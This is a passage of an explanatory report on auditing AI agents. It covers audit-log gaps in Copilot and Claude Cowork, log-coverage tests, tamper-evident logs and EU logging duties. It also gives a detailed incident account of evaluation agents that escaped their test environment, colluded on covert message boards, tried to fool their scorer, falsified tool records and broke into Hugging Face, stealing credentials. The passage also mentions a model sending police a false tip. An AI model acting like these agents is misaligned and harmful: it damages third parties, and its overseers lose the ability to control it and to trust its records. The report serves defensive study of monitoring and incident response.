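Many developers save their work to Git before letting an agent touch it, and several commenters on frontpage recommend this. It is a good habit, but the Git history usually sits in the project folder, where the agent can delete it too. Snapshots and backups need the same protection from the agent as audit logs.

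Undo buttons are less dependable. Antigravity's undo button did not restore the emptied files, possibly because a separate program, rather than the editor, had changed them. Gemini CLI can save a checkpoint before it modifies a file, but the user has to turn the feature on. Leaving the repair to the agent after a serious mistake is also unwise. Vanlightly would hesitate to let an agent in Gemini CLI's state try, since it was wrong about what was on the disk and might have done more damage.

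How much work snapshots can recover depends on how often the computer takes them and how long it keeps them. With hourly snapshots, a user loses at most an hour's work if someone notices in time. If the company keeps snapshots for a week but discovers the missing files after three weeks, the last snapshot containing them has been deleted. The retention period has to be longer than the detection delay, which could be months for a rarely opened folder.

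None of this helps once an agent has read a secret. Restoring the configuration file would not have removed the passwords from the AI provider's servers. The only remedy is to replace them, as Cloudflare did with its exposed tokens.

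## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Cowork: actions missing from the audit log

To find out whether an agent opened a certain file, an investigator will usually search the audit log for the file's name. In 2025 and 2026, customers of Microsoft and Anthropic could run that search and find nothing even though an agent had read the file. Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes left the file's name out of its log entry, and Anthropic's audit logs left out Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, altogether.

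### The file that Copilot did not name

Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found the Copilot problem on 4 July 2025 while testing a product feature that relied on Copilot's audit records. Korman writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that when Copilot summarised a file, the log normally listed it. But if the user asked for the summary without a link to the file, the log did not show that Copilot had read it. This could happen with any file, including ones the user had never opened through Copilot. It also happened by accident, which is how Korman noticed it.

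Korman describes the log as empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* is more specific. According to the article, the log still had an event for the conversation, but the event did not name the file. That was a serious omission because Microsoft does not also log an ordinary file access by the user when Copilot reads a file for them, so the Copilot event was the only audit record that should have named the file.

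According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit event's AccessedResources field gives each file's name, address and sensitivity label, what Copilot did with the file, and whether Microsoft detected a planted instruction in it. If a file is not listed, the event has nowhere to record these details, including any warning about a planted instruction. The event identifies the prompt and the reply by number but does not contain their text, so an investigator cannot identify an unlisted file from the event alone.

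### Microsoft's decision not to tell customers

Korman's account of his messages and a call with Microsoft is the main source for the company's reasons. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the next day. It rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and declined to give it a CVE number. It explained that it issues CVE numbers when customers must act to stay protected, whereas this fix would reach Copilot automatically. On 14 August, it told him that it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

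The first reason is weak on its own, since EchoLeak had received a CVE number that June even though customers did not need to act then either. The severity rating probably made the difference. Korman accepts that withholding a number from a flaw below "critical" follows Microsoft's policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong, and on this flaw he has the better argument. The fix corrected only new records, so customers needed to stop treating their old logs as complete, which they could not do unless someone told them.

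The gap may also have been old. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed it a year earlier. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Microsoft had known for months. The OECD's entry on the case, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), describes no specific harm, but the faulty log is the first place anyone would have looked for evidence of it.

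### Searching logs from before the fix

In records from before 18 August 2025, a match for a file's name shows that Copilot used the file, but the lack of a match is very weak evidence that it didn't. An investigator looking into an employee who left for a competitor should therefore search by person instead of by file name, and pull out every Copilot event that lists no files. Many of these will be innocent, because Copilot doesn't need a file to reword a paragraph.

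Other records may help to narrow them down. Microsoft also stores Copilot conversations in the user's mailbox for compliance purposes, and a company that still has these records can retrieve them through a Microsoft API. Office 365 for IT Pros checked the mailbox records after the fix and found a list of the files Copilot had consulted, apparently a recent addition. Older records may lack the list, but the text of a summary often makes its source document obvious.

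Office 365 for IT Pros also ran its own test of the fix, asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to or citing it. This time the audit record included the files' names.

Less than two weeks after the fix, Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found another gap in Copilot Studio, the Microsoft tool companies use to build their own agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative change that left no record, though Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged: changing an agent's sign-in settings, changing its conversation logging, sharing it and publishing it. Someone with editing rights could have opened an internal agent to anonymous visitors and turned off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change. The visitors' questions would have been missing too, because Microsoft logs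 Copilot conversations only for signed-in users.

### Claude Cowork during its preview

Claude Cowork carries out office tasks using a person's files and connected services. In March 2026, when Cowork was still a research preview, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* stated that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which a company's compliance software uses to retrieve records. Cowork kept its conversation history on each employee's computer, where administrators could not manage or export it.

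Anthropic disclosed this on a help page and told customers not to use Cowork for regulated work if they needed an audit trail. But it turned Cowork on by default, and an owner could turn it off only for the whole organisation. A company that missed the help page could have had Cowork working on its files without an audit trail.

Administrators could get a partial view through OpenTelemetry. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the events that Cowork can send to a company's own log collector. For each tool call, the events include the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, the size of the result and whether a person or a setting approved the call. A shared identifier links all events that followed from one prompt. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* reports that when Cowork left its preview, the company added events for files read or modified.

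Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes the remaining gaps in this export. It sends nothing until an administrator enters a collector's address. Current versions leave out prompts, replies, tool inputs and the paths of files Claude touched unless the company changes a policy on its devices. Without that change, the record shows a tool call but not which file it involved, so an investigator has much the same problem as with Copilot. The policy has no effect on sessions started on the web or in the mobile app. If a company restricts Cowork's network access and forgets to allow its own collector, the software silently drops the events.

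### What Anthropic records now

In August 2026 Anthropic extended the Compliance API to Cowork and Claude Code as a beta for Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a single transcript for each session, with the prompts, replies and tool activity and a verified user identity. Anthropic has since added more products. This is the coverage in its November reference, Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*:

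| | In the transcripts | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Cowork; Claude Code on the user's computer; Claude Science; Claude in Chrome; the add-ins for Microsoft and Google office programs; Claude Tag, which works in Slack | Claude Code in the cloud; Claude Code used with a developer key or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud; local sessions under a zero-retention arrangement |
| Conversation | Prompts and replies | The model's reasoning; the system prompt |
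| Tool calls | Inputs and text results, cut at 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more | Images and PDFs; for local sessions, also web search results and the output of code execution |
| Files | Text that passed through a tool call | Anything that never reached Anthropic's servers |

The transcript omits search results, so if a prompt injection in one of them changes an agent's behaviour, a reviewer can see what the agent searched for and what it did next, but not the injected text.

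For sessions on a user's computer, Anthropic builds the transcript from requests that reach its servers, and warns that it does not show "what occurred on the device". A renaming loop like Cursor's would again appear as a single command. A company can record some of the missing activity by running its own security sensor inside the virtual machine where Cowork executes code. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes this option as a beta.

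Some turns in a transcript are labeled "not_captured". This can mean that Anthropic has no record of the turn or that it withholds the record under its data policies, and the customer cannot tell which. If someone cancels a reply before it finishes, the transcript omits the part that had already appeared.

The audit log itself is a separate and much less detailed record. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists events such as sign-ins, invitations, file uploads and deleted conversations, but no event for a tool call. An auditor who asks for "the audit log" could therefore learn almost nothing about what an agent did.

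### Six kinds of gap

| Gap | Example | What an investigator finds |
|---|---|---|
| The action was never recorded | A changed sign-in setting in Copilot Studio | Nothing |
| The record lacks the object's name | A Copilot summary without a link | An event that a search for the file misses |
| The product is outside the log | Cowork before August 2026 | Records of other products only |
| Recording began too late | A Compliance API enabled after staff started using Cowork | Nothing from before that day |
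| The record has expired | A local session older than the retention period | Later sessions only |
| No person is attached | A Claude Tag session with no recorded initiator | The agent's identifier |

Gaps caused by starting to record late are the easiest to prevent, but they can't be filled afterward. In its course for administrators, Anthropic tells them to set up recording before staff get access, because transcripts of sessions on users' computers exist only for periods when the Compliance API was on.

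Records can also disappear before their retention period ends. Deleting a Slack channel deletes its Claude Tag transcripts, and deleting a chat deletes any cloud session that Claude started from it. A company that may need these transcripts later has to copy them to its own storage first.

Missing identities can mislead an auditor who doesn't know they are missing. When a scheduled Cowork task runs in the cloud, the API lists the agent as the session's owner and puts the person behind it in a separate field. A search for an employee's cloud sessions therefore omits the scheduled runs that employee set up. OpenAI had a harder version of this problem in 2026, when it could not trace some images to users.

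### How to test log coverage

Log coverage is the share of an agent's actions that appear in the audit log. To measure it, a company needs to know what all the actions were, and the simplest way is to perform them itself.

Datadog's researchers created an agent in Copilot Studio, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then looked for the events that Microsoft's documentation lists. After 30 minutes they found only two related events. They waited 24 hours before concluding that the others were missing, because events can take time to appear in the log.

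Where possible, the tester should also compare the agent's trace and the audit log with a record kept by the system that holds the data, such as a file store or database. Suppose a company gives its office assistant a test folder and a list of tasks, and gets these invented counts:

| Test action | File store's own log | Agent's trace | Audit log | Audit log, with file name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
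| Summarise a file | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Summarise a file without linking to it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Share a file | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rename files with a script | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 41 | 31 | 20 |

The audit log has 31 entries for 70 actions, or 44 per cent coverage. Only 20 entries name the file, so useful coverage is 29 per cent. The overall figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If the script had renamed 300 files instead of 30, coverage would have been 9 per cent with the same logging. The separate rows are more informative because they show that this company can trust its log for ordinary summaries but should not use it to investigate sharing.

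Reads that appear in only one of the two records are worth following up. If a read is in the file store's log but not in the trace, the agent may have reached the data by a route nobody was monitoring. If it is only in the trace, the read may have failed, or the file store's log may be incomplete.

The tests have to vary the wording of requests. The gap Korman found depended on a few words about links, so a hundred ordinary requests might not have revealed it. The tests also need enough repetitions to catch an intermittent fault. If a log randomly loses one action in 20, a test of 20 actions has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of finding nothing wrong. It takes 59 actions to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

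One round of testing isn't enough either. Datadog confirmed in October 2025 that Microsoft had fixed all four events, but by 13 November two had stopped appearing reliably, including the one for changes to sign-in settings. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 they could not reproduce the problem, but Datadog was still seeing it when it published that month. A company could run a short test every week and raise an alert if an expected event is missing.

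Customers of hosted products may have no independent record to compare with the audit log. Copilot's file reads appear only in Copilot's own events, so a customer can check whether planned actions are logged but cannot check ordinary traffic this way.

Even a log of every tool call can leave out why an agent acted. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, ran 240 simulated agent tasks and put a fault in half of them, such as a planted instruction or a summary that dropped one of the user's conditions. With a log of tool calls alone, their checks found 16.7 per cent of the faults. With OpenTelemetry's standard records, they found 23.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the clean runs. With their own format, which also records what enters the model's text and memory and how summaries change it, they found 98.3 per cent with no false alarms. They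 designed the format around the types of fault they planted, so it would probably do less well on faults they had not thought of.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Once a record exists, the company has to be able to show that nobody changed it. An append-only log accepts new records but does not let its users edit or delete old ones. A hash chain makes any such change visible. Each record gets a hash calculated from its own content and from the hash before it:

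hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth record, hₙ is its hash and H is the hash function. If someone changes record 2, its hash changes and no longer fits the hash stored with record 3. Deleting or reordering records in the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

The person could recalculate every later hash, or cut off the last few records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. To catch this, the company has to keep a recent hash somewhere that person cannot write to. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system that can publish these hashes on a public ledger.

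The chain adds little processing time or storage. In their tests, seven of the eight kinds of record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to produce, and the slowest took 81.6. Records averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand. Screenshots are the exception, taking up hundreds of megabytes or more per thousand.

None of this helps with an action that was never logged. A hash chain would have preserved Copilot's faulty events exactly as recorded, with the file names still missing. A hash chain of Anthropic's audit records from March 2026 would have passed every check even though the records contained no Cowork activity. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged channels as an unsolved problem, along with attackers who flood the log.

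Cowork's telemetry includes a counter that rises with each event in a session. If it rises by one each time, a missing number means an event was lost. But the counter can't expose a session that sent no events at all. To detect one, the company needs a second record from the receiving service, as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose.

### The private data in a full log

The records most useful to an investigator are also the most dangerous if they leak. Anthropic warns that web addresses, credentials and personal data are not masked in its transcripts. If an agent opened a file of passwords, as in the case NordLayer reported, the transcript could contain them for six years, the default retention period for sessions on users' computers, and anyone with access to the transcript could read them. Even the telemetry without content includes employees' email addresses and the paths of connected folders,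 and an error message may repeat part of a request.

Complete records also create legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows Copilot consulted a file, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file, however briefly Copilot looked at it.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest splitting the record. The main log would hold identifiers as keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and the full text would go into a separate store that is encrypted or open to only a few people. If the hashes were ordinary ones, anyone with the log could hash a list of likely names and look for matches. An auditor with the key can still find every action that involved a particular file, and has to open the separate store only when the text itself matters.

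A shorter retention period reduces the damage from a stolen log, but it also removes evidence. In organisations set up for HIPAA, the US law on health data, Anthropic keeps transcripts of local sessions for at most 30 days. With that limit, if an investigation had started two weeks after the three-week NordLayer leak ended, the transcripts of the first sessions would already have been deleted.

### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

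The EU AI Act will make some of this record-keeping compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes two groups of these systems: those used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement (Annex III), and AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I). An assistant that summarises contracts would not normally count as high-risk, but it might if a company used it to rank job applicants.

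Three articles set out the duties:

- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. As the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out, the log must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. Remote biometric identification has a more exact list, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result.
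- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the system, to keep the logs under their control. The period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for organisations that use the system, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains.

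These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already in use by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 12 does not specify what a log entry must contain, except for biometric identification. It does not mention tool calls or file names, so it is unclear whether an entry like Copilot's that omits the file would satisfy it. The six-month minimum for retention is easier to apply. Anthropic lets customers choose a retention period as short as 30 days, and a company that chose 30 days and used Cowork to screen applicants would probably have to export the transcripts and keep them itself.

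## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026: alerts that did not stop an intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the agents ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were looking for material that would help them cheat on the test, such as stored answers, and were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July.

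OpenAI's monitoring raised a valid alert two weeks before the intrusion. Staff traced it to the right agents but let the test continue. Unlike in the Copilot and Cowork cases, gaps in the log were not the main problem.

### Three weeks of alerts

OpenAI later published a technical report with times for the main events. Combined with Hugging Face's account, it gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What people did |
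|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep inside OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic knocked out a shared service, and an alert followed | Staff found a compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | No new alert | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Signs of an intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on the 13th |
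| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests at OpenAI | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies made the link |

Intruders often run a port sweep, a search for machines that accept connections, before moving through a network. Besides the port sweep, the responders on 27 June learned that the agents were using Artifactory, an internal service for software packages, as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before. But because the test required them to hack something, "it's the hacking test" may have sounded like an innocent explanation.

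After the outage on 4 July, staff found an administrator-level compromise, including an unauthorised user account, and rebuilt the service with the flaw blocked. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detection and response still did not know about the message board or appreciate its significance, although responders had found it eight days earlier. The rebuild fixed the software flaw but did not deal with the agents that were cooperating to get round their limits.

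The agents reached an outside website again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, a few hours after the evaluations resumed, and had another message board by that afternoon. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents on the main board. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's account mentions no alert of the company's own during that time.

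The next alert came at 12:03 on 19 July. During the investigation, at 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 16:48 they created an administrator account. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

OpenAI did not yet connect any of this with Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the connection when its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them because an intruder had used them. It had also recorded the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI was investigating. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first read files from a Hugging Face production server.

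All three of OpenAI's alerts came at a weekend. That probably mattered less than it might seem, since staff investigated each of them.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate signs worth attention from the daily noise in its security records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intrusion was detected by correlating those signs, several of which together pointed to an intrusion although none was conclusive alone.

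Some invented numbers show why correlation helps. Suppose a company has 500 servers and watches each one for five weak signs, such as an unfamiliar program starting or a request for a password file. Each sign appears on a given server on 2 per cent of days for innocent reasons. An alert for every sign would mean about 50 a day. If the signs are independent, the chance that at least three of the five appear on the same server on the same day is

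P = 10(0.02)³(0.98)² + 5(0.02)⁴(0.98) + (0.02)⁵ ≈ 0.000078

Across 500 servers, that is one false alarm every 26 days. An intrusion with a 70 per cent chance of producing each sign would still trigger the rule 84 per cent of the time.

Real signs are less independent than this. A software update, for example, can start new programs and contact new addresses on every server at once. A monitor can also group signs only if they share something, such as a server or an account, and these agents kept changing both. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's engineers, who had to connect thousands of faint signs across several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. The route that worked was hidden among thousands that failed. A language model may recognise a combination that nobody wrote a rule for, but Hugging Face gives no figures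 for how often its model misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

The correlation did not bring a quick response. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, says the system linked the signs but did not raise the alert's severity, so nobody paged the on-call team. noze, in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, instead says the correlation was missing. Hatagale's account fits better with Hugging Face's own statement that correlation flagged the compromise.

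The agents first read a production server's files early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, which suggests that nobody acted until Monday. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys. These refusals were among the stronger signs. David C's advice to watch for runs of failed tool calls applies well here, because a program that processes datasets has little reason to keep asking for keys it isn't allowed to have. Despite the refusals, the agents opened one stored secret containing 136 keys.

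Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, lists some habits that distinguished the agents from a human intruder. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed expert commands with malformed ones, and left references to the benchmark in their searches. Elastic recommends using these habits only as supporting evidence, which is sensible because a faulty script also repeats itself. Elastic puts more weight on outcomes, such as a data-processing server starting a command shell or someone using a credential in an unusual way. An intruder can vary the commands but will usually need some of those outcomes.

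### Data leaving through an ordinary service

The agents moved data in several ways, most of which would not have looked like a bulk export. The signs from the Salesforce case only partly apply.

| Data movement | Signs that could apply | Signs that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Download of four private code repositories | A new device on the company's private network; unfamiliar objects | New destination, since the agents put a copy in Hugging Face's own cloud storage |
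| Download of a private 731 MB file | Volume above that account's baseline | A fixed size limit, since large downloads are normal for a company that hosts datasets |
| Upload of a private 16 MB archive in five encrypted parts | A read of private data followed by an upload to a public dataset | Volume; a search of the contents |
| Upload of command results to public datasets | A production server writing to a dataset unrelated to its job; requests at fixed intervals | New destination; volume |

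A running total of data sent out would not have caught the archive, because even the full 16 MB, sent in five parts averaging about 3 MB, is tiny for Hugging Face. Hatagale puts the number of actions that sent data out at 56, or 0.3 per cent of those recovered, so a monitor that watched only for exports would have had few chances to detect the intrusion.

The data's destination was no more helpful for detecting the intrusion. Customers routinely upload datasets to Hugging Face, and its production servers read and process them. The agents stored their results in public datasets on the same platform and retrieved them from there. They also used public file-sharing and text-sharing sites, which noze points out have excellent reputations. A list of approved domains would have failed here, as it did in EchoLeak.

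Comparing each server's actions with its current job would have been more useful. A server preparing a customer's dataset for display has no reason to write to someone else's. This check resembles Shavit's audit of tool calls, except that the permitted actions come from the job instead of a user's request. Such jobs vary much less than requests to an office assistant.

The timing was another sign. According to OpenAI, software that the agents had placed on the servers checked a public dataset for new instructions every five seconds. That is too regular for a person, but many legitimate programs run on similar schedules, so a monitor would also have to check whether the dataset was unfamiliar.

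Meanwhile, anybody could read some of the stolen data. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes two of the public repositories, which the security company found through its own monitoring during the incident. The company listed 544 objects in them and retrieved 510. These objects, which the agents had uploaded over about eight and a half hours, included a cloud credential that was still valid when it appeared.

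Hugging Face had sent every file in the two repositories to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, but a malware scan looks for harmful programs and would not flag a stolen password. Searching the files for the company's own secrets would have suited the problem better, although the agents had encrypted most of what they stole.

Hugging Face also used its network records to estimate the damage, and found no sign of a bulk extraction from the internal database the agents had read. Dubach warns that this does not prove that no data was sent out. Records of connections and data volumes can rule out that a large database was copied, but a few rows sent in an encrypted file would not stand out from normal traffic.

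### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

On 27 July Hugging Face published a reconstruction of the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in 6,280 groups between 9 and 13 July.

Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken over a server belonging to another company's customer and used it as their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that server. They reconstructed individual commands from the logs and matched them with records from Hugging Face's own platform, including its data-processing servers.

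The analysts also had to decode what the agents had encrypted. According to noze, a plain text search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the analysts found the rest after recovering the agents' key. If the company had replaced only the secrets found in the first search, the other three quarters would have remained in use.

Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for this work, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The analysis then took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials never left Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

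| Day | Actions recovered | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

The first two rows add up to 4,914 actions, 28 per cent of the total, that the agents took before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's own logs could have recorded few of these. It was lucky to find the rest in the agents' logs, because the agents had administrator rights on the server that held those logs and could have deleted or changed them. Matching the agents' logs with Hugging Face's records guards against false entries, but only for actions that reached Hugging Face.

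METR's team had much fuller records of the agents' side. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' reasoning, and a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's answers. METR found from the models' reasoning that they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it. Many of them had impossible tasks and had already worked out the hidden string they were supposed to find, but wrongly believed the scorer would reject it unless they appeared to have obtained it properly. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they obtained it.

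METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to analyse the transcripts, but still had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers caught those errors but expect that others remain.

### What nobody could recover

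Hugging Face's total counts only the actions it could recover, and its analysts decoded most, but not all, of the encrypted material. HiddenLayer also could not read a significant part of what it downloaded.

Most of the transcripts also lack some of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments were sometimes reset and lost their recent history. METR estimates that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the researchers estimated when they happened. They checked their estimates against the exact times of tool calls, which OpenAI retrieved for only 20 calls.

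The records from before the intrusion are even less complete. OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory on 6 July erased the live message board. OpenAI had preserved the old service's storage, but METR's team saw only one transcript from before that date. METR's copy of the later board dates from 20 July, a day after the agents gained wide control of OpenAI's research systems. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board but could not rule it out.

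The two companies' timelines also differ. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents first ran commands with full control of the outside server at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates its first confirmed case to 11:34. The companies may be using different evidence or different standards of proof. An investigator with only one timeline could be seven and a half hours off when choosing which logs to search.

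### From an alert to a shutdown

OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. It previously monitored models' written reasoning mainly when staff used models for coding, and much less in research runs like these. The new system examines reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions in training and evaluations, and OpenAI wants it to cover every run where a model has tools. OpenAI is also adding sensors on its machines, decoys, and checks for unusual volumes of outgoing data.

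The rules for responding have changed as well:

1. The monitor flags something worrying, and OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the run.
3. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI is still building a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. It is also developing tools to find and halt every run of a given type. These would have helped in July 2026, when staff had reported by July 23 that every run using the research model's family was shut down, but found another version still in use on July 29.

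The third step is the most valuable change because it makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. It would have stopped the runs by about 12:33 on 19 July, half an hour after the 12:03 alert, unless staff had cleared the alert. Even if the notification had taken another half hour, the runs would have stopped 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. A pause wastes some of OpenAI's computing time and delays a test, but wrongly continuing can harm another company.

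The 30-minute goal for notification runs from when the monitor flags an action, not from when the agent takes it. If the monitor reads a transcript six hours late, staff can meet the goal and still learn of the action six and a half hours after it happened. OpenAI does not give a target for how soon the monitor should read a transcript.

### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The agents first read a production server's files at 04:38 on 11 July, so the alert would have gone out by early 10 July.

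The timing is plausible because by then the agents had been reaching the internet for two days and had taken over the outside server. They also wrote openly about this in their reasoning, where a monitor could have found plenty of evidence. METR quotes one agent reacting to the message board with "OH MY GOD!" and another describing it as "a covert mailbox among agents". Some of the agents planned to falsify their records but did not try to hide their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read it.

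METR's report supports the claim only to that extent. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes, which were outside the agreed scope, and had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI does not identify the activity that would have triggered the page or say how often the monitor raises false alarms.

OpenAI may also have fitted the monitor to the case it already knew about. It acknowledges that hindsight improved its searches of old transcripts for this kind of behaviour. If the monitor benefited from the same work, a test on the July transcripts is weak evidence of how it would handle the next incident. OpenAI's automatic reviewer of tool calls existed before the incident, so this problem is less likely to affect its result. In preliminary tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined, but OpenAI again gives no false-alarm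 rate.

False alarms would be a particular problem in a hacking test, because every agent has a legitimate reason to write about breaking into something. Suppose 20,000 agents run in a week and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for 1 per cent of them. Staff would get 200 false pages, more than one an hour, each with a half-hour deadline. Real alerts could have outnumbered these in the week of the intrusion, since about 1,200 agents used the board, but in most weeks nearly all the pages would be false.

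Hatagale proposes a fairer test. Hugging Face released its reconstruction in a form others can replay, so a company can run its detector over the recorded actions and note which action first triggers an alert. It should then run the same detector over an ordinary day's work and count the false alarms. OpenAI could publish both results for its monitor. A test on an incident that the monitor's designers had not studied would be better still.

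A model that reads transcripts can also misjudge them. METR's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read transcripts and found that it often adopted the agent's point of view. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. OpenAI does not name the model behind its monitor, but a monitor with the same tendency could accept an intruding agent's justifications for its actions.

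METR found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, in which an agent had made the record show one command while another ran. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different runs, but they are hard to reconcile as they stand. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the preparations for them were visible earlier in the same transcripts. These cases are still a good reason to compare an agent's trace with a record from the system that received its request, as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose.

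Even a perfect monitor would only have paged OpenAI's staff, who had already received a valid alert on 27 June. Under the new rule, they would have had to decide whether that alert was false, and they might have called it a false positive because the activity came from a hacking test. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised contact between agents and attempts to get round restrictions. The responders had seen both that day, so a clear list would have given them less discretion to let the run continue.

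OpenAI also needs a rule for restarting evaluations. It stopped them after the July outage and resumed them about two days later, after fixing one flaw but without addressing the agents' cooperation. Its new response plan will define who can approve a restart. That person should have to see every finding from the earlier alerts, including those the on-call staff thought were harmless.

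## Found within days or after months: UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI's staff had a valid alert two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. They apparently had no warning when an agent broke into an Australian government website in June, and found out only by searching old records. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent the police a false murder tip. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, an alarm revealed agents' misconduct within three days.

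The delay in cases like these has four stages:

1. Recording: the action reaches a log or transcript that someone can search.
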